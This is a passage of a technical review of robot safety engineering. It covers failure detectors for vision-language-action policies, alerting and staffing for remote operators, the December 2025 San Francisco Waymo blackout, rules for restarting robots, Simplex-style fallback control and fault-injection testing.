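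A mean detection time of 0.33 doesn't show whether the alarm came before or after the mistake. Researchers usually label a whole rollout as a success or a failure without marking when it went wrong. To find that moment, Park and colleagues gave videos of failed rollouts to GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and asked it for the first frame that shows an irreversible mistake or after which the robot clearly can't recover. On LIBERO-10, this frame came on average 40% of the way through OpenVLA's failed rollouts and 48% of the way through π0's.

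Four machine-learning researchers checked the labels for 76 rollouts and agreed in 91% of their ratings. They saw the model's answer before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely, but the labels are probably good enough for averages.

Almost half of a failed rollout is therefore normal behaviour. Park and colleagues designed their detector, Hide-and-Seek, to allow for this. Training raises the highest score in each failed rollout above the highest score in successful ones, wherever that peak occurs, then pushes the scores after the sharpest rise above those before it. The sharpest rise came 42% of the way through the rollout for OpenVLA and 47% for π0, close to GPT-5.2's labels, which training never used. This is good evidence that the policy's internal activity changes when something goes wrong, and that the detector isn't just responding to a long rollout.

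On LIBERO-10, Hide-and-Seek's average alarm came 2% to 8% of the rollout before the labelled mistake, with a balanced accuracy of 83% to 89%. On new tasks with OpenVLA, the average alarm from a version of SAFE came 27% of the rollout too late. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was 86% on familiar tasks but only 71% on new ones. On a real arm that moved cubes, toys and bowls, Hide-and-Seek scored between 91% and 97% on the same measure. Those real-arm tests had 36 or 40 rollouts each, and the new tasks closely resembled the familiar ones.

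Liu and colleagues made a similar check, using a smaller model to label the mistakes. Their failed LIBERO-10 rollouts last 535 frames. At the warehouse robot's 20 motions a second, that would be about 27 seconds, which allows a rough conversion:

| Detector | Average alarm, OpenVLA | Average alarm, π0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 2.2 s before the mistake | 1.2 s before |
| FIPER | 13 s after | 4.7 s after |

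These averages leave out the failures that each detector missed, and they depend heavily on the labels for when the mistake happened. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that it came about a quarter of the way through the rollout for both policies, whereas Park and colleagues put it at 40% and 48%. The two teams recorded separate rollouts but used the same tasks and policies, so most of the gap probably comes from the labelling. The gap is at least four seconds, which is longer than ReAP's lead. With either set of labels, FIPER's alarms on OpenVLA are late and ReAP's are early. But if Park and colleagues' labels are closer to the truth, many of ReAP's alarms came so early that it may have been responding to a difficult starting position instead of a mistake.

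A designer needs to know how many alarms leave enough time to stop, and the average lead time doesn't show this. An average lead of two seconds could mean that half the alarms come five seconds early and the other half one second late. The time needed is the sum of the delays in detecting the problem, reacting and braking. ReAP's predictor takes about 0.08 seconds, including the policy's own computation. Some monitors also wait for several high scores in a row. The one in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) waits for three frames, which adds about 0.1 seconds at 20 frames a second. With the warehouse robot's 0.1 seconds of reaction time and 0.3 seconds of braking, the total is almost 0.6 seconds. An alarm that comes less than 0.6 seconds before the harm is too late for this robot, even if it improves the detector's score.

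The same fraction of a rollout can also mean very different times. A detection time of 0.33 is nine seconds into a 27-second task but more than three minutes into a ten-minute one.

### What a timer would score

In most of these tests, failed rollouts run to the time limit, so elapsed time alone can identify them, as it could have in SAFE's simulated tests. Suppose every successful LIBERO-10 rollout finishes within 300 frames. A timer that raises an alarm at frame 301, without using a camera, would flag every failure and interrupt no success. Its mean detection time would be 0.56 and its time-weighted accuracy 72%, above ReAP's 70% on OpenVLA. If the slowest success took 500 frames, the alarm would have to come later, and the timer's time-weighted accuracy would fall to 53%.

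*EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early-warning claims, argues that a visual monitor has to predict failures better than elapsed time, the robot's state and its recent actions already do. It also says researchers should fix the thresholds before collecting new rollouts, and measure warning time from when the alarm has been processed and delivered. In its own tests, a monitor gave a small improvement in fixed settings, but the paper concludes that useful warning of a failure's onset "remains unconfirmed".

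Timers are still useful. If a delivery that normally takes a minute has taken three, the robot should hold position and ask for help. But a customer who pays for a learned detector should get earlier warnings than a timer would give.

### New scenes and new wording

Any advantage over a timer may disappear when the robot's surroundings change. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested SAFE's alarms after adding clutter and new objects, changing the lighting and rewording the instructions. They then tried a remedy called SAFECAST, which trains and calibrates the detector on additional rollouts of the policy in altered scenes and with reworded instructions.

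Their main measure, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures flagged. The table shows its average over nine alarm thresholds, from strict to very lax. It also includes a detector that raises an alarm in every rollout.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm every time | 53% | 83% | 73% | 77% |
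| SAFE | 71% | 86% | 41% | 75% |
| SAFECAST | 75% | 87% | 54% | 81% |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every column of the results table. But with π0 on the real arm, raising an alarm in every rollout would have produced a higher F1 score than either method. This is partly because more than half of those rollouts failed, and F1 doesn't include successful rollouts that correctly raised no alarm.

Missed failures are a more serious problem, and they appear at the stricter thresholds a working robot would need. At the setting meant to allow false alarms in 10% of successes, SAFE's F1 with π0 on the real arm was 17%, which means it flagged roughly one failure in ten. SAFECAST's F1 of 30% corresponds to about one in five. A change of scene can therefore make a calibrated alarm miss failures as well as raise false alarms, and the missed failures are harder to notice. The effect varied a great deal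 between policies. With π0-FAST, SAFE's F1 at the same setting was 63%.

More variety doesn't always help. In simulation, adding every kind of altered scene and instruction the team had devised generally worked less well than adding only distracting objects and paraphrases. SAFECAST also can't restore the false-alarm guarantee for changes nobody anticipated, and its measures don't account for when the alarm sounds.

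ReAP has similar trouble with new tasks. On three LIBERO-10 tasks that Liu and colleagues left out of its training, its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 68%. That result is somewhat optimistic, because they calibrated the thresholds on successful rollouts of those same tasks, which a robot facing a truly new task wouldn't have.

### Why most alarms may be false

The policies in these studies fail much more often than would be acceptable in a working robot, so the alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in a warehouse.

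Suppose a good policy fails in 50 of 1,000 rollouts. A detector that catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 10% of successes has a balanced accuracy of 90%, higher than any in the ReAP comparison. It misses five failures and raises 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are true.

With OpenVLA's success rate of 53.6%, the same detector would raise about 418 true alarms and 54 false ones per 1,000 rollouts, and miss about 46 failures. Nearly nine in ten alarms would be true, even though the detector's error rates are unchanged.

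ReAP's rates on OpenVLA, applied to the better policy, would give about 41 true alarms and 258 false ones. FIPER's rates would give 34 true alarms and 66 false ones, but most of the true alarms would come too late. A detector that catches 90% of the failures could interrupt at most 4.7% of the successes if at least half of its alarms are to be true.

Late alarms reduce the benefit further. Suppose 30 of the 45 true alarms in the first example come early enough to act on. Someone who responds to all 140 alarms then prevents at most 30 failures, or about one for every five responses. This ratio gets worse as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to catch and more successes to interrupt.

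### Acting on the alarm

Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms on the real robot without acting on them. This let them compare all the monitors on the same rollouts, but it can't show whether stopping the robot would have helped. The survey *Physical AI* defines lead time as the interval between an alarm and a specified failure event. It adds that an alarm isn't false merely because somebody intervened and the failure never happened. When a robot acts on an alarm, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't.

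*RESCUE* (2026) evaluates whether an alarm is worth acting on by comparing the median time of the alarm with how long a rollout remains recoverable. It also describes PREFAIL, a method that identifies the latest useful moment to intervene when a robot lifts and places objects. A designer can use this deadline directly to check whether an alarm comes in time.

Park and colleagues tested an intervention that needs no alarm. They sampled several action chunks from π0 at each step and executed the one with the lowest failure score. This raised the success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%, eliminating about a quarter of the failures. Some mistakes can evidently still be avoided when the score is computed, if the policy can produce a better chunk.

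Stopping at the alarm doesn't always prevent harm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests a monitor for learned safety margins. In one simulated benchmark, about 23% of trajectories were still unsafe even with the system set to stop at the alarm. In those cases, the alarm must have come too late or not at all, or the stop must have failed.

### Sensor faults, slow failures and sudden contact

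The strongest evidence for a timely response concerns frozen camera images. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a fault in which both cameras kept repeating one image while the arm moved. Their safeguard, which uses fixed rules and needs no training, compares changes in the image with the movement measured by the joint sensors. If the arm has moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old.

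The safeguard ended all 2,000 attempts, across 40 tasks with π0, in what the team calls "timely safe failure". The robot made two more small motions after the fault was detected. Without the stopping rule, it made about 259 more, which would take 13 seconds at 20 motions a second. With no misses in 2,000 attempts, the miss rate for this fault is below 0.15% by the 3/T rule.

"Timely" here means within the team's own limits on detection and further motion, not within a stated number of seconds. The category of unprotected failures is broad enough to include every attempt with a simpler safeguard that held the robot still for 97% of the policy's queries but never formally ended the attempt. That robot was much less dangerous than one that kept moving. Yu and colleagues also don't guarantee that the arm won't hit anything while it stops.

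When images were only three frames late, the simpler safeguard held the robot so often that no attempt succeeded, whereas ActFovea completed 86% of attempts. Distinguishing late images from frozen ones therefore keeps the robot working. For safety alone, the warehouse robot's watchdog can already catch a frozen camera within 1.5 seconds by checking the image count, without analysing the picture.

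Slow failures are the next most promising case. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes handing over to a stronger policy and is unrelated to the safety filter of the same name, describes failure in long tasks as a "slow spiral". A robot that stalls, drifts away or keeps missing its grasp gives a detector many seconds to respond. Hide-and-Seek and ReAP suggest that, on tasks like those in the training data, an alarm can often come near the first mistake. This is enough to justify a pause or a call for help, but not to let people rely on the alarm for protection, because the detectors miss many failures even on familiar tasks.

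A dropped object is a harder case. The grip may loosen gradually, which leaves time to lower the load, or the box may slip out at once. A box that falls from 1.2 metres reaches the floor in half a second, but the robot needs 0.6 seconds to respond and stop, and stopping the arm wouldn't catch the box anyway. Keeping people out from under the load protects them in both cases.

These comparisons provide no evidence that an alarm would come in time if a robot suddenly made contact with a person. Their tasks involve objects such as cubes, plates and cloth, and their labels record whether the robot finished the task. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, for example, counts an attempt as failed if it never reaches the last phase. If an arm struck someone's hand and then put the bowl in the right place, the attempt would count as a success, and an alarm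 at the moment of contact would count as a false alarm.

A gripper moving at 0.5 m/s reaches a hand 10 cm away in 0.2 seconds. An arm with the warehouse robot's reaction and braking times needs 0.4 seconds to stop, so even instant detection would be too late. The arm has to be moving slowly before the hand comes that close, or be unable to push hard enough to injure the hand.

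## Alerting an operator and restarting

A robot should reach its safe state before it asks an operator for help. Even an instant alarm can come too late to stop an arm, so an alarm that depends on a person's response can't be relied on for protection.

### How quickly people take over

The best measurements of takeover time come from driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, reports that drivers typically need a few seconds to take back control from an automated car. They are quicker when the situation is urgent, when the car alerts them by sound or vibration, and when they have practised a takeover earlier in the same experiment. They are slower when they are holding a phone or looking at something else. Takeover times also vary more when the average is longer, so conditions that slow the typical driver make some drivers very slow.

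*Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that a study's average hides these slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Participants also know they are in an experiment. The meta-analysis covers how soon they took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

Suppose a supervisor takes three seconds on average to press stop on the warehouse robot, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. With the scanner, the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs 1.09 m of clear space. If it relies on the supervisor instead, it needs 8.6 m for a three-second response. For a six-second response, two standard deviations slower than average, it needs 16.4 m, which is longer than many aisles.

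A remote operator also has to notice the request and understand an unfamiliar scene, and the connection adds a delay. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 0.15 seconds for staff in the US and 0.25 seconds for staff abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, covers seven driverless-vehicle companies and reports average delays of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. One company's worst case was half a second, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

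Markey's office worries that such delays could be deadly if a car needs advice to get out of danger. That is a fair criticism of any car that depends on advice in an emergency, but a faster connection wouldn't solve the problem, because the person is much slower than the network. Once a robot has reached a safe state, an extra half second hardly matters. Several of the companies say their cars move to something like a safe state if they can't reach remote staff in time, typically by pulling off the road.

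### What an alert should contain

An operator who gets a message saying only "Robot 14 needs assistance" has to find out everything else before deciding anything. A better alert from the warehouse robot would contain five things:

| Part of the alert | Example |
|---|---|
| What the robot is doing now | Holding position in aisle 7 with its motors on and a 15 kg box 1.2 m above the floor |
| Why it stopped | It paused twice, and its planned motions still disagree |
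| How long it can stay like this | 55 minutes, until the battery reaches its reserve |
| What the operator should decide | Which of the two shelves in this image should the box go on? |
| What happens without an answer | It lowers the box when the space below is clear, and cuts the power after 55 minutes |

An operator with several requests can use the time limit to decide which to answer first. The last row is the easiest to forget, because designers tend to assume that somebody will answer. A robot with no plan for an unanswered request will wait wherever it is.

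The question should be about a fact the operator can check. An operator has to look at the image to answer "Which shelf?" but may answer "OK to continue?" with a quick yes without looking. The image also needs a time stamp, because an aisle that was empty ten seconds ago may not be empty now.

Operators sometimes give wrong answers even to good questions. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies had said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An operator's answer should therefore have the same limited authority as the policy's output. It can help the robot choose a shelf, but it must not override the scanner or shorten a stop.

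The robot may also reject an operator's good suggestion. Smith raises the possibility that a car might reject all of its remote assistant's suggestions. In that case, the operator needs to know which limit blocked the suggestion, or the two may repeat the same exchange several times while the aisle stays blocked.

### Alerting people nearby

A robot holding position looks much like one that is switched off, and people beside it can't see the operator's screen, so it needs a light that shows the difference. Under IEC 60204-1, yellow indicates an abnormal condition and blue indicates that somebody has to act. The warehouse robot could show yellow while it holds position and add a flashing blue light when it needs someone to come. An unlit lamp should never mean "safe to touch", because the lamp may be broken.

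The robot should alert people with sound, which reaches those facing away, and with light, since some workers are deaf or wear ear protection. A robot that beeps for an hour will annoy everyone nearby until somebody covers the speaker. A short sound when it stops and a longer one before it moves again should be enough.

People nearby may also have to move the robot. When a driverless car is in their way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release the controls to the firefighters. These steps take time that they need for the fire. On a warehouse robot, a clearly marked brake release with a printed instruction next to it can avoid most of this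 procedure.

### How many alerts one person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with excessive alarms for decades. Under ANSI/ISA-18.2, the process-industry alarm standard, about six alarms an hour is acceptable for one operator and about twelve is the most one can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and operators are likely to miss some of them.

False alarms waste operators' time and also lead them to respond to fewer alarms. In laboratory tasks, many people respond to roughly the same proportion of alarms as turn out to be true, which is called probability matching. In the earlier example of a policy that fails in 50 of 1,000 rollouts, a detector raised 45 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about a third were true. An operator who responded to a random third of the alarms would deal with only about 15 of the 50 failures.

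Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots, and each sends one help request an hour. A request takes two minutes to answer, so five operators have time to answer 150 an hour. But each operator would get 20 requests an hour, well above the refinery limit of twelve. Staying within that limit would take nine operators. The comparison is rough, because a plant operator has other work to do and some alarms need a long investigation.

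An event that affects every robot can overwhelm the operators. If the lights fail and each of the 100 robots requests help six times an hour, the operators receive 600 requests an hour but can still answer only 150, so the backlog grows by 450 an hour.

If each robot waits for an answer before it continues, the backlog can't exceed 100 requests, but most of the fleet stops. The operators answer 2.5 requests a minute, so each robot gets one answer every 40 minutes. It works for ten of those minutes and waits for the other thirty. About 75 of the 100 robots are then stationary at any moment, and the fleet gets close to that level within half an hour.

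Staffing for the worst hour would require 20 operators on duty, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. If 30 robots stop because the lights are out in the same aisle, the software should combine their requests into one so that an operator can answer them together, but a wrong answer would then affect all 30 robots. An answer that makes the robots more cautious, such as "stay out of aisle 7", can take effect at once, but a second person should first check any answer that lets them continue.

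Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for driverless cars. None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often remote staff help their vehicles. Waymo says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes to handle.

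### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

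In a later filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) set out the company's timeline. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, filed the records of its emergency services two weeks afterwards. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | The first firefighters at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
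| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stationary Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its rides |
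| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says the total includes stops for ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

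Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA says this is an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

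The backlog doesn't explain every stopped car. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours, but one was already blocking the fire crew at 2:20 pm, long before the spike. That car may have stopped for another reason, such as the fire or the traffic around it.

Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman, who called the event an "operational management failure" and didn't think the cars' software had failed. He is right about the staffing, but the software also determines where a car waits and what it does if nobody answers. The cars could usually cross a dark junction safely on their own, and Waymo had added human confirmation as a precaution when its fleet was small. In the blackout, this precaution made hundreds of cars depend on the same group of people at once. After 30 seconds without an answer, a car could have crossed as at a four-way stop if its own checks allowed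 it, or pulled over if they didn't.

Smith, writing within days of the blackout, suspected that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests can't cope when requests outnumber staff. Poor sorting can make delays much longer than the shortage alone would. Some of the cars were blocking one another, and answering a blocked car before the one in its way achieves nothing. Smith argues that companies should manage the cars as a connected system, and plan with local officials for lost communications and overwhelmed staff.

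Waymo staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. According to SFCTA, the company told a hearing in March 2026 that it had also introduced a form of triage and given its hotline staff more training. It apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

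Marking a region is the most useful of these changes, because the same question then has to be answered only once for the whole fleet. But it works only for blackouts. During a flood on 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service that day (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). The following Monday it paused rides before a forecast storm (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Taking the whole fleet off the road in advance is a sensible fallback when there is a forecast, but nobody can forecast an earthquake, one of the city's main worries.

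The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has approved Waymo's expansion without ruling on the blackout. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), its staff asked how Waymo protects riders during major disruptions and accepted the answer. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys, as they had blocked transit in San Francisco. The staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safe driving on public roads.

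The California DMV's new rules require autonomous vehicle companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and let emergency officials order cars out of an area electronically, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A state bill, SB 1246, would add standards for remote operators and for technicians who attend in person. The bill was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly in August 2026, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). One version of the bill would give companies five minutes to clear an obstructing car that can still drive and 30 minutes if the car needs staff or a tow truck, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

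### Who may restart the robot

A robot that has stopped safely can still injure someone when it restarts, often the person who came to help. Suppose a worker presses the emergency button, reaches under the arm to free a trapped strap, and asks a colleague to release the button. If releasing it restarts the arm, the arm could hit the worker's hand.

Clearing a stop must therefore permit a restart but not trigger one. The EU machinery regulation requires this for emergency stops, and it is a good rule for any stop that a person has to clear. On the warehouse robot, someone presses a reset button, and the safety PLC checks that the cause of the stop has gone. The robot starts only after a separate start command. The PLC should respond when the reset button is released, so that a button that is jammed or taped down can't clear the stop. The button should be out of reach of anyone standing under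 the arm, in a place where the person pressing it can see all around the robot.

Who may give the start command depends on why the robot stopped:

| Reason for the stop | Who may restart it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walked into the scanner's zone | The fallback side, automatically | The zone has been clear for two seconds |
| A failure detector raised an alarm | The robot, at most twice per rollout | The score has dropped with a new image |
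| The main computer froze | A remote operator | The computer's messages have been on time for a minute |
| The robot touched something unexpectedly | A person at the robot | Nobody is trapped, and nothing is damaged |
| A joint sensor or brake failed | A technician | The repair is complete, and the stop works in a test |
| Someone pressed the emergency button | A person at the robot | The reason for pressing it is over, and everyone is clear |

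The automatic restart in the first row is acceptable only if nobody can be near the robot without the scanner detecting them. If a worker could crouch in a blind spot, a person has to give the command to restart the robot. A remote operator can't authorise a restart after unexplained contact, because the robot's cameras may not show what is underneath it.

Before restarting, the software must also discard any action chunk from before the stop, since it was planned for an earlier scene. It must then set the joint controllers' targets to the arm's present position before the power returns. Otherwise, an arm that sagged while the power was off will jump toward its old target. Moving slowly for the first few seconds gives people time to get out of the way if someone has overlooked a problem.

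### Returning control without rapid switching

Automatic restarts can make a robot switch repeatedly between the learned policy and the fallback controller. Suppose the fallback controller takes over at 0.30 m from a shelf and returns control as soon as the distance is 0.31 m. The policy drives forward, the fallback takes over again, and the robot rocks back and forth in front of the shelf.

The original Simplex architecture avoided this by disabling the main controller until a person enabled it again, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They propose an automatic return under a stricter condition than the one for the takeover. Their simulated rover drives at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 0.20 m to stop. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within

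0.20 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.41 m

of an obstacle. The terms are the braking distance, a safety distance, and an allowance for gaps between the sensors. Control returns to the neural network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.40 m is the distance the rover can travel in five steps of 0.1 seconds, so the fallback can't be needed again immediately.

Phan and colleagues' second method is to simulate the network for a number of steps and return control to it if it wouldn't trigger the fallback. That is practical for a network that works from a few measurements, but a VLA would need simulated camera images, so the distance rule suits the warehouse robot better. A poor return rule wastes time, but as Phan and colleagues point out, it can't make the system unsafe, because the takeover rule still applies.

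A distance rule for restarting the network works only if something increases the distance. If the warehouse robot's fallback stops it 5 cm from a shelf and holds position, the robot will never meet the condition. The rover's fallback therefore brakes to a stop, picks a random safe direction, turns, and drives that way until the network can take over again.

The network may still repeat its mistake, so Phan and colleagues retrain it while the fallback is in control. At each step, the network proposes a motion that the rover doesn't carry out. A simulation works out what the motion would have led to, and the training penalises motions that would have required the fallback. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456, which produced about 71,000 training updates. The team then tested each version of the network on its own from the same 1,000 starting positions:

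| Training updates after the initial training | Runs that needed the fallback | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, which concentrate on situations the rover actually gets into. In a second test, on a simulated insulin pump, a deliberately undertrained network needed the fallback in all 1,000 runs before retraining and in none afterward.

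The results are convincing for small networks in simulation. The rover's network has two hidden layers of 64 units, and the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing. Retraining a VLA with billions of parameters mid-shift would be much harder, and every robot in the fleet would soon be running its own untested version. A warehouse would do better to record the situations in which the fallback took over, retrain one policy on all of them, and test it before installing it.

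### Backing up and trying again

A robot can also recover from some failures without changing its policy. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, October 2026) uses a small detector that reads the policy's internal activity, as SAFE does. If the estimated chance of failure passes a threshold, the arm backs up along its recent path, and the policy tries again from there. The idea is that policies learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so an arm that has made a mistake is often in a position that was rare in the policy's training.

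The robot records how the arm moved, not what the policy commanded. If a shelf blocked the arm from making a 5 cm push, reversing the command would move the arm 5 cm behind its starting point.

Landeg and Tambe tested the method, Backtrack, with three policies on LIBERO-10, which they call LIBERO-Long. The figures are averages over 2,500 simulated attempts per policy.

| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
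|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

Attempts in both columns were allowed the same amount of time, so the gain doesn't come from longer attempts. The figure for π0.5 is probably too high, because Landeg and Tambe chose the settings partly on the same test runs. In the runs they didn't use to choose settings, the gain was 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6. The gains for the other two policies held up.

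False alarms limit the method, because retracing a good attempt can ruin it. If Backtrack rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS

where F and S are the shares of attempts that would otherwise have failed and succeeded. On an easier set of tasks, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time. Rescuing every failure there would gain 0.8 points, and spoiling just 1% of the successes would lose 1.0. On the easier tasks, the measured effect was mostly small, and three of the nine results were slightly negative.

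π0.5 did clearly worse on the long tasks with one setting, which combined a lower alarm threshold with a retreat that continued until the estimate improved. Its success rate fell from 94.7% to 92.8%. A fixed, shorter retreat at the same threshold raised the success rate slightly, so the longer retreats may have used up the available time. In a separate test on recorded attempts, lowering the threshold to the same level raised the false-alarm rate from 2.0% to 6.1%.

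Backtrack hasn't been tried on a real robot, and it restores only the arm, not the scene. A dropped box stays on the floor, and the arm may knock over something else on its way back. If the retreat goes back past the moment of a grasp, the gripper opens, which would be dangerous if it were holding a 15 kg box above somebody. On the warehouse robot, the scanner and the fallback controller would have to stay active during the whole retreat, and the fallback side would have to block any command to open the gripper unless the load is resting on something.

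### When to stop retrying

Backtrack has two rules that any automatic restart needs. After each retreat, it turns the alarm off for a set number of steps, usually 50, to give the policy time to do something different. This is reasonable for a detector that only looks for failed tasks, but the scanner must never be switched off this way. Backtrack also allows at most three retreats per attempt. Landeg and Tambe tried limits from one to five with π0.5 and found none clearly better than another, as success rates differed by only 0.6 percentage points.

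Repeated retries probably add little, because each failure makes a lasting cause more likely. Suppose half of all failures are bad luck, where another try works 60% of the time, and the other half have a lasting cause, such as a box glued to the shelf. The first retry then succeeds 30% of the time. If it fails, the second succeeds 17% of the time, and if that fails too, the third succeeds 8% of the time. Each retry also gives the arm another chance to damage something.

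When the robot reaches its limit on failed attempts, it should hold position and alert an operator. Restarting it shouldn't reset the count of failures. If the count resets with each new rollout, a robot limited to three attempts can keep failing at the same shelf all night. The system should count failures by box and shelf as well as by robot, and share the counts across the fleet, because the next robot runs the same policy and will probably fail there too.

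## Testing the fallback and proving it good enough

A fallback controller can work in every demonstration and still fail too often to protect people. Its acceptable failure rate depends on how often the policy does something dangerous.

### How often the fallback may fail

In the earlier example, the warehouse robot's policy needed rescuing once every 100 hours. Engineers call each of these moments a demand on the fallback. A fallback that failed on one demand in 10,000 gave one dangerous failure in a million hours, which is the highest rate PL d allows and the target here.

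If D is the number of demands per hour, the rate of failures that could injure someone is

D × [c + (1 − c) × p]

where c is the share of demands in which whatever misled the policy also disables the fallback, and p is the chance that the fallback fails on any other demand. With D at 0.01, the part in square brackets can't exceed 0.0001.

| Fallback | Fails on | One failure that could injure someone in |
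|---|---|---|
| Just good enough | 1 demand in 10,000 | 1,000,000 hours |
| Perfect, except for a shared cause in 1% of demands | 1 demand in 100 | 10,000 hours |
| Triggered only by a detector that misses 10% of dangerous moments | 1 demand in 10 | 1,000 hours |

A detector that misses only 10% of dangerous moments would be better than most of those tested on learned policies, but its miss rate would still be 1,000 times too high. It can still help the scanner. If it stops the robot in nine out of ten dangerous moments, the scanner has to act only once in 1,000 hours and can be allowed to fail one time in 1,000. This holds only if the moments the detector misses are no harder for the scanner than the rest.

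The figure of one demand in 100 hours has to come from measurement, and small counts give imprecise estimates. If engineers record ten demands in 1,000 hours, the true rate could be as high as 17 per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. To meet the same target at that rate, the fallback could fail on no more than one demand in 17,000. Engineers should count demands by reviewing recordings, because counting only the fallback's takeovers leaves out every demand the fallback missed.

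Hardware faults count against the same allowance. Suppose the stop circuit develops a hidden fault once in a million hours. If nobody tests the circuit for a year, it will almost certainly be needed before a test finds the fault, so this fault alone uses the whole allowance. With a thorough self-test every 24 hours, only about one such fault in nine would still be undetected when the circuit is next needed.

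As calculated earlier, 30,000 staged emergencies without a failure would show that the fallback fails on fewer than one in 10,000. But these tests give little evidence about shared causes unless the staged emergencies have the same causes as real ones. To measure c directly, engineers would need 30,000 real demands. At one per 100 hours, that would take three million hours, as long as testing the policy with no fallback. The argument against shared causes therefore has to rest mainly on separate sensors, clocks and power, and on deliberately breaking parts to check that the separation works.

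### Breaking the robot on purpose

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately and recording how the system responds. For the warehouse robot, a test team could use the finished machine, its final software and dummies in place of people:

| Fault | How to cause it | What to measure | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost communication | Unplug the main computer's cable to the fallback side; separately, switch off the Wi-Fi | Distance to standstill; final state | At most 25 cm after unplugging; a safe state is always reachable without Wi-Fi |
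| Frozen camera | Send the policy the same image over and over, on schedule | Time from the last real image to braking | At most 1.6 s, and the scanner still stops the robot for a dummy |
| Crashed policy | End the policy's program but leave the message program running | Time from the policy's last image to braking | At most 1.6 s |
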